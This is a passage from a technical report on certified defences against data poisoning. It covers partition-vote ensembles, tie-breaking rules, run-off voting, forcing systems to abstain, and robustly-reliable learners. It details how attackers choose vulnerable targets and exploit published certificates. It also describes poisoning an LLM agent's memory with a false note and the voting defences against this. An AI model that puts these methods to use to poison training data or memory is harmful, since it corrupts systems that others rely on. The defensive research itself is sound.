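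The learner that achieves this rate also takes a vote, but with parts of a fixed size. It splits n examples into about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) examples each, so an attacker who replaces ηn examples can affect at most one part in seven. If η is 1%, each part has about 14 examples however large the dataset, so more data adds voters without making each one more accurate. The two-ring result does not apply to this learner because it covers only learners whose error on clean data keeps falling. Gao and colleagues note that a learner can resist a fixed share of poison only if its clean error is at least proportional to that share.

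Both results assume that some model in the class is always right. Noisy labels make the attacker's task easier. Suppose an input's label is close to a coin toss. In n tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √n, so an attacker who knows the target's label can reverse the majority by changing roughly that many labels. This raises the error rate of a learner that predicts the majority label from about 50% to nearly 100%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner is vulnerable in this way. For some distributions, an attacker can force an error rate at least twice that of the best model in the class.

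Randomness helps the learner against these attackers. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe a learner that picks its model at random, favouring models with fewer errors on the training data. Its risk exceeds the error of the best model by about √(d·η), and no learner can do much better. Ignoring constants, the excess is 10% for d = 10 and 0.1% poison (η = 0.001), compared with 1% when labels are noiseless. They also prove that a learner can keep such a guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices before poisoning the data.

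The share of weak inputs also depends on the geometry of the problem. For linear classifiers and points spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, Gao and colleagues put the threshold at a poisoned share of about 1/√D. If D is 10,000, a learner can classify about 99% of inputs correctly and certify them against 0.002% poisoning, while an attacker who flips 20% of the labels can fool a standard learner on 99% of them. In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies close to any plane through its centre, so a small tilt of the boundary can change the label of most points. In experiments on undefended models, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable.

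These bounds show how the risk scales, but their constants are too loose to predict the risk for a real system. The bounds are also averages over random targets, so a risk of 1% means that one target in a hundred is vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for that one. In the example with rare kinds of input, no learner can prevent this, because the attacker can replace all the data relevant to the target.

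### How an attacker could find weak inputs

An operator who displays vote shares as a measure of confidence also reveals the certified radius. An attacker sees these votes too late to poison that ensemble, but could use them to plan an attack on the next one if the operator regularly retrains on much of the same data.

An attacker without access to the votes could train a copy of the model. The copy also gives some idea of which base classifiers to attack, but the attacker must then get the poisoned examples into the right parts. Wang and Feizi dispute that adjusting a few pixels makes this easy with the original hash function, which adds up pixel values. They propose a hash that multiplies each pixel by a random weight before adding. However, an attacker who knows the weights can try small variants of an image, and with 50 parts, about one variant in 50 will be assigned to the part the attacker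 wants.

Keeping the weights secret would be more effective. To flip Q in the worst case, an attacker needs to change the votes of four of the 25 classifiers that vote for class 3. If poisoned examples fall into the 50 parts at random, the attacker needs eight or nine on average to reach four different class 3 voters (ignoring the classifiers that vote for other classes). The certificate does not count this benefit, because it assumes that the attacker knows everything.

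Some operators might publish the radii themselves. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, showed that attackers can exploit published certificates, but in test-time attacks, not poisoning. Their attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the test input. In that setting, a certificate proves that no change to the input below a certain size alters the prediction. The attack has two stages:

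1. While the prediction is still the original one, the attacker takes steps slightly longer than the certified distance, so that no step ends in a region where success is impossible.
2. Once the prediction is wrong, the altered input has a certificate of its own. It tells the attacker how far the input can move back towards the original without losing the wrong prediction, which makes the change harder to notice.

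On CIFAR-10, at the lower of two noise levels, the attack succeeded on 91% of images, and for 87% of the images attacked it found the smallest change of the five methods compared. Its median change was 0.83, against 0.92 for the next best method. On ImageNet, at the same noise level, it also found much smaller changes but succeeded less often than that method, on 63% of images against 82%.

Only part of this applies to poisoning. A test-time attacker can obtain a new certificate after every step, but a poisoning attacker gets new radii only when somebody retrains the ensemble, which rules out most of the step-by-step search. A poisoning attacker could still use published radii to choose which inputs to try first. Withholding the radii achieves little if the vote shares are public. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about their setting, where an attacker can reconstruct the certificates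 from the class probabilities. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, which makes attacks harder but does not stop a determined attacker from building a substitute model.

### How much targets differ in difficulty

How much an attacker gains by choosing targets depends on how much the targets differ. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on networks without certified defences in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. Their attacker makes imperceptible changes to training images, without changing the labels, to make the network assign a particular wrong class to a particular test image. The attacker could usually modify 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, that is 500 images, which count as 1,000 insertions and deletions. An ensemble of 50 classifiers can certify a prediction against at most 25 insertions and deletions.

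One experiment used an attack called gradient matching to try to move each of 100 test images of planes into each of the nine other classes, which gives 900 pairs of target and wrong class. The attack crafts poisoned images so that training on them pushes the network in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. Over eight trials per pair, it succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. But it succeeded every time for 58.67% of the pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

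To predict which targets are easy to attack, researchers trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded each network's prediction for every test image after every epoch. An image's ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is the share of its 4,000 predictions that are correct. In each of the ten classes, they then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They ran eight trials for each image and each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 72,000 runs. For images of planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images.

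Part of this difference is trivial. Clean networks almost always misclassify one of the low-EPA images, a car with an EPA of 0.0275, so attacks on it rarely had a correct prediction to overturn. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues left these pairs out of a later analysis, but the 72,000 runs include them.

A smaller comparison avoids this problem. It used images of planes that the attacker wanted the network to classify as birds, and the lower-EPA group contained only images that the clean network classified correctly with confidence above 0.98.

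| Group | Average EPA | Final confidence in the correct class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 0.9985 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 0.9999 | 90.5% |

The final confidence was slightly higher for the easy targets. An image can therefore look safe at the end of training and still be an easy target if the network was less consistent about it earlier.

EPA is much less useful for ranking ordinary images than for separating the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, it was −0.511. The dominant prediction score, a variant that does not require the true label, measures how often the most frequent prediction occurs. Its correlations were −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for Bullseye Polytope.

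The choice of target seems to matter more when the budget is small. For images of dogs, gradient matching had the following success rates.

| Share of training images poisoned | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The choice of wrong class also matters. Averaged over 100 images of ships, the success rate was 67% for the hardest wrong class and 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues propose two measures that take this into account. The first, the poisoning distance, is the size of the smallest single training step that makes a clean network assign the wrong class to the target. The second is a lower bound on the share of poison needed to produce the network that results from this step. Each measure correctly ordered the hardest and easiest wrong classes for eight of the ten true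 classes. The lower bound is not a certificate for the input, because less poison might produce a different network that makes the same mistake.

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, EPA did not predict which targets were easier to poison. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the high-EPA targets, 84.4% of the middle group and 25% of the low-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too little data per class to learn the task well, which made their predictions during training too noisy to be informative.

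### Whether a narrow vote marks an easy target

The vote gap of a partition ensemble might predict an attack's success better or worse than these measures. No attack within the certified radius can succeed, but beyond it, the results for undefended networks only hint at how well the vote gap would predict success. The dominant prediction score is the closest parallel because it is a kind of vote share. Its voters are networks trained on all the data, with different random starting points and training times, whereas the voters in DPA are trained on different data. If vote gaps behaved like the dominant prediction score, they would identify the most extreme cases but rank the rest poorly.

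EPA's failure on TinyImageNet is another reason for caution. Each base classifier in a 50-part ensemble on CIFAR-10 is trained on only about 100 images per class, fewer than the networks for which EPA failed. Whatever made training behaviour uninformative on TinyImageNet may also affect these classifiers, although a vote among 50 of them could average out some of the noise.

Wang and Feizi attacked partition ensembles trained on the reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. In their backdoor attack, the attacker puts a black patch on some training images, relabels them as one chosen class, and later puts the same patch on test images. The table gives the share of patched test images that the ensembles assigned to the chosen class.

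| Patch | Poisoned images | Single network | Ensemble of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

An ensemble of 16 base classifiers can certify predictions against at most 8 insertions or deletions, so it resisted some attacks hundreds of times larger than its certificates cover. Wang and Feizi attribute this to "poisoning overfitting", in which an attack becomes less effective when the dataset and the number of poisoned images shrink in proportion. When 32 poisoned images are split among 16 parts, each base classifier trains on only about two of them.

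These figures do not establish whether narrow votes are easier to flip, because they are averages over all test images and a backdoor attacker can put the patch on any input instead of looking for a weak one. A direct test would be to attack one ensemble at several budgets with poison made for individual targets, then compare the success rates on uncertified inputs with different vote gaps.

### Attacks on a group of inputs

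Sometimes the attacker knows only which group the test input will come from, such as loan applications from one district. This is usually called a subpopulation attack, and Hanneke and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of attacks on a known input. Per-input certificates still limit the damage, because an attacker within the budget can change predictions only on the group's uncertified inputs.

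Certified accuracy for the whole test set can hide a weak group. If a group makes up 2% of the test set and none of its members is certified, the overall figure falls by at most two percentage points. An operator who already has the radii can easily compute certified accuracy for each group, but only for groups they think to check.

Inputs from small groups may be easier to attack. If a group supplies 1% of the training data, an attacker who can replace 0.1% of all examples can replace a tenth of that group's examples. Groups of equal size can also differ in how vulnerable they are. All ten CIFAR-10 classes have the same number of training images, but Xu and colleagues found cats and dogs easier to attack than most other classes. Even when the target was the wrong class that was hardest to induce, the attack succeeded on 92% of cats and 91% of dogs, compared with 57% of planes. Clean networks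 were also less accurate on cats and dogs.

### Extra checks and finding the target

Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance and give them extra protection, such as manual inspection or a check for disagreement between models. The vote in a partition ensemble already provides such a check, because the operator can calculate each input's radius when the input arrives.

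Suppose that an operator reviews every input with a radius below 3. An attacker who moves four of Q's votes from class 3 to class 5 gets the wrong prediction by 23 votes to 21. That result has a radius of 0, so the input goes to review. To avoid review, the attacker has to move seven votes and win by 26 to 18. The same reasoning gives a general rule. If an input has radius r on the clean data and the operator reviews everything with a radius below T, an unreviewed change of prediction takes at least

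r + T + 1

insertions and deletions. With fewer, there would be a training set within r changes of the clean data and within T changes of the poisoned data, and the ensemble trained on it would have to make both predictions at once.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, reviewing every image with a radius below 9 would mean reviewing at least a fifth of the test set, and most of those images would probably never be attacked. An attacker who only wants to delay a decision could also try to push inputs into review.

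A different approach is to look for signs that someone has attacked a particular input. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) describes one such method, which Hammoudeh published earlier with Daniel Lowd. It estimates how strongly each training example influences a prediction and searches for test inputs with an abnormal pattern of influence.

Standard influence estimates often fail at this. In one experiment, Hammoudeh trained a network on 10,000 ordinary images and 150 handwritten zeros, which stood in for the poison. The standard methods did not rank these zeros as especially influential when the network classified other zeros. The network's errors on the zeros had become extremely small during training, which also shrank the gradients that the estimates rely on. Rescaling the estimates improved a standard measure of ranking quality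 by a factor of up to 25.

Hammoudeh tested the full method, which also tries to undo the attack, on speech, text and images. Unlike a certificate, the method has no proof, and he notes that attackers who adapt can easily evade most defences without one. But it can be used on inputs with a radius of zero, where certificates offer no protection.

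## Ties between classes and how they are broken

A tie occurs when two or more classes share the highest number of votes. The system can then choose one of the tied classes by a fixed order, choose one at random, or abstain. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) uses a fixed order and chooses the tied class with the lowest class number.

### A fixed order favours some classes

Inputs Q and R from the 50-classifier example have the same vote counts, and three changed votes can produce a tie on either one. R's rival, class 1, wins that tie, so three votes are enough to change the prediction for R. Changing the prediction for Q to its rival, class 5, takes a fourth vote because class 5 loses the tie.

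Whether ties go to the smaller or the larger class number is only a convention. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers in which the training examples closest to an input vote with their labels and ties go to the larger class number. Under this rule, Q would take three votes to change and R would take four. DPA gives ties to the smaller number, and the CIFAR-10 classes are numbered alphabetically, so airplanes win every tie and trucks lose every tie.

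In security applications, a fixed tie-breaking order can consistently help the attacker. An intrusion detector called UNAD labelled network traffic as benign whenever its vote was tied. *UNAD+* (2026), which describes its successor, reports that ties made up 15.1% of the original's predictions on one dataset and 2.5% on another. UNAD had no certificate and had not been poisoned, but an attacker who wanted it to miss an intrusion would only have needed to cause a tie. The successor avoids ties by giving more accurate detectors more weight, which made little difference to overall performance. In a certified ensemble, an attacker could also influence any weights calculated from the training data, so the proof would have to account for this.

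An operator could instead rank the classes by caution, so that a tied vote on a possible intrusion counts as an attack. The operator has to choose the order without looking at the votes or the training data. If ties went to the more common class in the training data, for example, an attacker might reverse the order with a few insertions. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) describes a similar risk in elections, where whoever chooses the tie-breaking rule can manipulate any voting rule that sometimes needs a tie-break.

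### What a tie costs the attacker

In DPA's worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to its strongest rival, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the gap is an even number 2m, then m changed votes produce a tie and m + 1 put the rival ahead.

If the gap is odd, 2m + 1, the winner still leads by one after m votes move from the winner to the rival. Moving one more of the winner's votes to the rival puts the rival ahead, while moving it to a third class produces a tie. Either way, the attacker must change m + 1 votes.

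| Vote gap | Votes to change the class if the current winner wins ties | Votes to change the class if the rival wins ties | If the system abstains on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2m | m + 1 | m | m for a refusal, m + 1 for another class |
| 2m + 1 | m + 1 | m + 1 | m + 1 for either |

For Q and R, m is 3. If the system abstains on ties, an attacker must change three votes to force a refusal on either input and four to force a different class. This is an improvement for R, where three changed votes would otherwise produce a different class, but a small loss for Q, where they would otherwise have no effect. Abstaining on ties never reduces the number of votes the attacker must change by more than one.

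The smallest ensemble of this kind has two voters. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a design from safety engineering in which two different networks classify the same input and the system returns "undecided" if they disagree. When they agree, the vote gap is two, so changing one vote makes the system return "undecided", and both votes must change for it to return a different class.

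An odd number of base classifiers rules out ties when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. For example, 51 votes can split 20–20–11.

Changing one vote can take more than one poisoned example if base classifiers are harder to change than the worst case assumes. In the earlier example with invented flip counts, changing Q's prediction took 22 label flips, but 18 are enough to move six classifiers to class 5 and produce a 25–25 tie. The exact calculation by Mohgaonkar and colleagues includes the tie rule as a constraint that the new winner must lead every lower-numbered class by at least one vote but only has to equal the higher-numbered ones. Removing the one-vote lead from that constraint would give the amount of poisoning needed to force at least a tie.

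No published attack appears to target ties in a certified ensemble. Forcing a tie takes only slightly less poison than making the rival class win outright, and an exact tie is hard to hit because poison that works slightly better than planned gives the rival the win. Refusals are easier to force in a system that also abstains when the vote is close. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) proposes abstaining on close votes as a defence against test-time attacks, using a statistical test of whether the leading class is really ahead.

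### Breaking ties at random

If the system breaks ties with a coin toss, the training data no longer determine the prediction on a tied vote. An attacker who moves three of Q's votes now gets class 5 half the time. Because the certificate guarantees that the prediction cannot change, Q's certified radius falls from 3 to 2. R's radius stays at 2, although an attack with three poisoned examples now succeeds only half the time. In general, an even gap of 2m gives a radius of m − 1 whatever the class numbers, and the radius for an odd gap stays the same.

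The operator could still promise that Q keeps its class with probability at least one half when three examples are poisoned. But if every query gets a fresh coin toss, a spammer who sends the same message twice has a 75% chance that at least one copy gets through. Deriving the toss from the input would make the result repeatable and restore a deterministic guarantee. Each input would then have its own fixed order of classes, which an attacker who knows the method could work out.

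A second kind of tie occurs when several training examples are equally close to the input and not all of them can vote. Nearest-neighbour classifiers usually choose among them at random, which makes it hard to prove anything about how poisoning changes the set of voters. Jia and colleagues instead rank the training examples by a cryptographic hash, so the order of any two clean examples does not depend on the poisoned ones.

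Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certify an ensemble whose base classifiers train on random samples of the data. The ensemble predicts the class that a base classifier is most likely to choose. Their certificate requires this class to remain strictly more likely than any other class under attack, so it holds under any tie rule. They also prove that no larger budget can be certified without further assumptions about the base classifiers, because for some learning algorithm a larger attack produces either a different class or a tie.

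However, they have to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of trained classifiers, so their certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence, whereas DPA's certificates have no error rate. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* points out that the error rate of such probabilistic certificates covers a test set of a fixed size, while a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs and the errors accumulate.

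### Run-Off Election

The run-off that Rezaei and colleagues propose replaces the plurality vote with two rounds, the second between the two leading classes. Ties in both rounds go to the smaller class number. If classes tie for second place, which would not matter in a plurality vote, this rule decides which one reaches the second round. The two classes in the second round share all the votes, so with an even number of base classifiers the gap is always even, and the order of the classes always affects how many votes the attacker must change. An odd number would prevent second-round ties, but the published experiments used 50, 100, 250 and 1,200 parts.

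To calculate a certificate, Rezaei and colleagues include the tie rule in the gap between two classes:

gap(c, c′) = n(c) − n(c′) + 1 if c wins ties against c′, and n(c) − n(c′) otherwise.

For c′ to overtake c, the attacker needs at least half of this number, rounded up.

An attacker can attack a run-off in three ways. In the earlier case, class 3 wins Q's second round by 31 to 19, and six classifiers voted for neither class 3 nor class 5 in the first round. Suppose four of those six voted for class 7.

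- **Class 5 wins the second round.** The gap is 12, plus one for the tie rule, so this takes at least seven poisoned examples.
- **Class 3 goes out in the first round.** Two classes have to overtake it at once. Class 7 is 21 votes behind and loses ties, so the attacker has to move 11 votes from class 3 to class 7. Class 3 then has 14 votes, class 7 has 15 and class 5 still has 19.
- **Class 7 replaces class 5 in the run-off and then beats class 3.** Overtaking class 5 takes at least eight poisoned examples, whatever happens in the second round.

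The shortest route takes seven, so the certified radius is 6. The second route is the hardest to calculate in general, because each vote moved from the leader to one rival closes that rival's gap by two and the other's by one. Rezaei and colleagues work out the best split between the two rivals step by step, starting from small gaps.

The table shows certified accuracy for the same base classifiers with and without the run-off, as Rezaei and colleagues report it.

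| Dataset and number of parts | Budget | Plurality vote | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.38% |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 500 | 32.42% | 37.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 49.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.36% | 21.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 40 | 18.99% | 23.16% |
| GTSRB, 100 | 5 | 46.16% | 46.09% |
| GTSRB, 100 | 20 | 22.84% | 26.86% |

The gains reach 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB, and tend to be larger at larger budgets. Randomness in training does not explain them, since results at a given budget varied by only about 0.2 points over 16 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. The run-off can do slightly worse at small budgets, and its accuracy on clean data is slightly lower too, because classifiers that are wrong about an input also take part in the final decision.

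The run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation when each example reached 16 classifiers. The run-off certified slightly fewer images than Finite Aggregation at a budget of 10 (46.14% against 46.52%) and slightly more at a budget of 60 (12.39% against 11.09%).

The paper also reports a gain of over 27 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, where certified accuracy was 19.93% with Finite Aggregation and 47.61% with a run-off between base classifiers that each average 32 networks. The run-off added only 0.66 points of that gain, since the same averaged classifiers reached 46.95% with an ordinary plurality vote.

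### Vote splitting in free-text answers

Votes are harder to count when voters answer in their own words. "January 2023" and "Jan 2023" mean the same thing, but a system that compares text treats them as different candidates. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that majority voting works only where answers can match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. Elsewhere, honest voters split their votes among different wordings of the same answer, and a smaller group that repeats one wording can win.

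Counting different wordings of the same answer separately could make an ensemble much easier to attack. Suppose that 50 language models all answer correctly, but in ten different wordings, each used by five models. If each poisoned example can change one model's answer, an attacker needs only six to make a single false sentence the most common answer. If the system counted all the correct answers together, the attacker would need 26, or 25 if the false answer won ties.

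In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) measured vote splitting in a related setting, where the attacker poisons an agent's memory rather than its training data. The agent answers questions about company policy from stored notes, and an attacker with an ordinary user account adds one false note. As a defence, the system draws five random samples of the retrieved notes, generates an answer from each and takes a vote. Sharma compared two ways of counting the votes. A string vote picks the most frequent text. In a verdict vote, a second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most frequent label wins. If two answers repeat the false claim in the same words and three honest answers say "I don't know" in different ways, the false claim wins the string vote with two votes to one for each honest answer, but loses the verdict vote by three to two.

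In one set of 15 runs, one per question, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with string voting and 13.3% with verdict voting. Both methods counted the same answers, so the difference, which affected 12 of the 15 questions, came only from how they counted them. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the attack succeeded against verdict voting in 37.8% of 450 further trials and Sharma did not repeat the string vote.

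A calculation also suggests that 13.3% was a lucky result for the defence. The agent retrieved 11 notes, one of them false, and each of the five samples contained five of them. At least three samples include the false note about 42% of the time, which is enough to win a verdict vote if the false note always determines the model's answer. At least two include it about 75% of the time, which is enough to win a string vote if the false answers match and the honest ones all differ. If only one sample includes it in that string vote, the result is a five-way tie. Sharma's proof counts this as a win for the attacker, but the actual result depends on the tie rule.

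A judge that can recognise a malicious answer could reject it without a vote. Grouping the answers by meaning demands less of the judge. *D-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that asks a language model whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing. If so, the system returns one of the matching answers word for word; otherwise, it reports that there is no consensus.

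## Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker who cannot change a prediction may still be able to make the system abstain. Levine and Feizi's ensembles always return a prediction, but an operator who can see each input's certified radius may prefer to answer only when the radius is large enough and send all other inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. The lowest radius at which the system still answers is its answer threshold. An attacker can force it to abstain by pushing an input's radius below that threshold, without changing which class leads the vote.

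### Certificates computed on poisoned data

The guarantee still holds if an operator's training set already contains poison, because Levine and Feizi measure the distance between two training sets by counting the examples that appear in only one of them. This count is the same whichever set is the starting point.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) proves a version of this for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. The proof requires the permitted changes to the test input to be reversible. Allowing the attacker to change up to three features meets this condition, but allowing them only to add features does not.

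The direction of the change also matters when a certificate gives different bounds for insertions and deletions. If an attacker has only inserted examples, recovering the clean data means deleting them, so the operator needs a certificate against deletions. DPA's certificate covers both. For bagging, where each base classifier trains on a random sample of the data, Jia and colleagues derive separate formulas. With 60,000 training examples, samples of 30 examples and a lead of 50 percentage points over the second class, their formulas certify a prediction against 816 insertions or 1,370 deletions. An operator concerned only with inserted poison can use the 1,370 figure.

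The operator sees only the radius computed on the data they have, and the attacker may already have lowered it. In the 50-classifier example, if an attacker moves three votes on input Q, class 3 still wins, as the clean radius of 3 guaranteed, but the operator now sees a radius of 0.

### The cost of silencing an input

A certificate on clean data therefore guarantees that the label will not change, but a system with an answer threshold may still abstain. The derivation below is this report's own. It uses DPA's radius formula and assumes, as DPA's proof does, that the attacker controls the vote of every base classifier whose data contains a poisoned example.

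Let p be an input's radius on clean data, and let the system answer only when the radius is at least t, where t is 1 or more. One poisoned example changes the vote gap by at most two, so it lowers the radius by at most one. Moving a vote from the winner to its strongest rival always lowers the radius by one, which determines the number of poisoned examples needed in three cases.

- **Silencing the input** means lowering its radius from p to t − 1, which takes p − t + 1 poisoned examples. (If p is already below t, the system abstains without any attack.)
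- **Changing the leading class** takes p + 1, as before. The new leader starts with a radius of 0, so the system still abstains.
- **Getting a wrong answer past the threshold** takes p + t + 1, the minimum already given for avoiding review: p + 1 to change the leading class and t more to raise its radius from 0 to t. ("Wrong" here means different from the prediction on clean data.)

With a threshold of 2, the costs for the three inputs in the 50-classifier example are as follows.

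| Input | Clean radius | To silence it | To change the leading class | To get a wrong answer past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 17 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Q starts with its top class ahead of class 5 by 25 votes to 19. After two votes move, the lead is 23 to 21, the radius is 1 and the system abstains. After four, class 5 leads by 23 to 21, and the system still abstains. After six, class 5 leads by 25 to 19 with a radius of 2, so the system gives the wrong answer.

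The third cost is exact when there are two classes. Additional classes can only raise it, because the new leader needs a large enough lead over all of them. They change the cost only for inputs that the system would not have answered on clean data (leaving aside thresholds so high that no other class could reach them). For example, if classes 0, 1 and 2 have 17, 17 and 16 votes, the radius is 0. With a threshold of 4, the formula gives a cost of 5, but the attacker needs 6.

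If the threshold rises by one, an attacker needs one fewer poisoned example to force the system to abstain on an input and one more to force a wrong answer. The two numbers always add up to 2p + 2, so changing the threshold only trades protection against one attack for protection against the other. Abstaining only on ties is a milder rule that reduces the number of votes the attacker needs by at most one.

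Real base classifiers may be harder to change than this worst case assumes, which can also alter the ratio between the amounts of poisoning needed to force abstention and to change the prediction. In the earlier example with invented label-flip counts, changing Q's prediction took 22 flips. With a threshold of 2, nine flips are enough to make the system abstain on Q, because moving three of the classifiers that voted for neither class 3 nor class 5 brings the vote to 25 to 22. Getting class 5 past the threshold takes 38 flips.

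If an operator wants every answer to match the clean one as long as the attacker makes at most b changes, the threshold t must be at least b, because an input with a clean radius of 0 can produce a wrong answer after t + 1 changes. But with a threshold of b, an input is safe from forced abstention only if its clean radius is at least 2b. By Rezaei and colleagues' figures for an ordinary vote on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, a system with a threshold of 10 would correctly answer 46.44% of the test images on clean data. Only 19.36% of the test images would be answered correctly and also have a radius of at least 20, so an attacker with a budget of 10 might be able to force the system to abstain on any one of more than half of the images it answers correctly.

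### Certifying that a label is correct

DPA's certificates guarantee a stable label, which may be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, wanted to certify that the label is correct. For each input, what they call a robustly-reliable learner outputs a label and a level η. The label is certain to be correct on two conditions:

1. A class of models chosen in advance contains one that labels everything correctly.
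2. The attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training examples. (Replacing an example counts as one change here, not two.)

A negative η means that the label comes with no guarantee, which they treat as abstaining.

A spam filter that ignores its training data and lets every message through shows the difference between the two kinds of certificate. No poisoning can change its output, so under the definitions of Gao and colleagues all its predictions, including the wrong ones, are certified against any poisoning budget. A robustly-reliable learner could guarantee these predictions only if its class of models contained nothing but this filter.

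The learner compares how well the data fits each possible label. Suppose there are 1,000 training messages. The best model that labels a new message spam makes 10 errors on the training data, and the best model that labels it harmless makes 60. The true model can only be wrong on corrupted examples. If at most 59 examples are corrupted, the true model makes at most 59 errors, so it must label the message spam. The learner therefore outputs "spam" with η = 5.9%. If the two error counts are equal, it abstains.

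To find the best model that gives the message a particular label, the learner adds 1,001 copies of the message with that label to the training data and retrains. The copies outweigh everything else, so the model with the fewest errors must give the message that label. This requires a training method that finds the model with the fewest errors, which is often infeasible. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that works for a broad family of data distributions when the attacker cannot choose which training examples to corrupt.

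The first condition is a strong assumption that an operator usually cannot check. DPA does not need it, but its guarantee is weaker.

### Why some forced abstention is unavoidable

An attacker cannot make this learner give a wrong label with a high level η, as long as both conditions hold. But Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still make it unsure about a chosen target. They therefore also define the η-robustly-reliable region, the set of inputs on which the learner keeps a level of at least η under every attack that corrupts at most a share η of the data.

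An input belongs to the region if and only if it gets the same label from every model in the class that differs from the true model on at most a fraction 2η of the clean training examples. A proof also shows that no other learner with the same kind of guarantee can protect any input outside the region.

The proof describes an attack. Suppose a rival model disagrees with the true one on the target and on 100 of the training examples. The attacker changes 50 of those 100 labels to match the rival. Two explanations now fit the data equally well. Either the true model is right and the 50 changed labels are false, or the rival is right and the other 50 are false. A learner that guaranteed either label for the target against 50 corruptions would be wrong in one of the two cases, so it has to give up the guarantee.

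The same factor of two appears in a vote with a threshold of b, where an input needs a clean radius of 2b to be safe from forced abstention. In both cases, the attacker can use the whole budget to weaken the evidence, and the remaining evidence must still rule out an attack of the same size.

How many inputs this leaves exposed depends on the task. For linear classifiers and data spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the unprotected share is at most about π√d · 2η, plus a small term for the limited amount of data. With nine dimensions and 1% of the data corrupted, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner stays confident on over 80% of inputs. By the same formula, the guaranteed share falls to about 34% in 100 dimensions and to zero above roughly 230.

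An operator cannot check the exact condition, because it refers to the clean data. Balcan and colleagues give a stricter test that uses only the data in hand. An input is in the region if all models with an error of at most 3η on that data agree about it. A similar rule holds for partition ensembles. If an input has a radius of 3b on data with at most b poisoned changes, its clean radius is at least 2b, so no other attack with a budget of b could make the system abstain on it at a threshold of b. These tests are useful if an attacker can try again. Balcan and colleagues mention federated learning, in which many parties train a model together, and an attacker who controls some of them might be able to make the training run again. An operator who finds too few protected inputs could collect more data or add other security measures.

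If no model in the class is perfect, the guarantee is weaker and the learner abstains more. Let ν be the error rate the operator assumes for the best model. The learner can be wrong even when η is sufficient, but only if every model with an error of at most ν on the clean data is also wrong about that input. An input stays in the protected region only if all models with an error of at most 2η + ν agree on it. With 1% corruption and a best model that is wrong 5% of the time, all models with up to 7% error must agree, compared with up to 2% when a perfect model exists.

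### Models flexible enough to fit anything

The learner is of little use with a very flexible class of models, because it has to abstain, even without an attack, whenever two models fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the input. Blum and Saless (2024) address this in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* by also considering a model's complexity. The operator supplies an input and a number b of poisoned examples to allow for, and the learner returns a label and two complexity levels. The lower level is the complexity of some model that gives this label and makes at most b errors on the training data. The label is correct if the attacker has added at most b examples and the true model's complexity is below the upper level. If the upper level is no higher than the lower one, the learner abstains.

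For example, a training set might have ten examples on a line, five negative followed by five positive. The target lies between the third and fourth positive examples. Complexity is the number of times a model switches between positive and negative along the line. The simplest model that fits the data switches once and labels the target positive. The table shows the minimum complexity of a model that labels the target negative.

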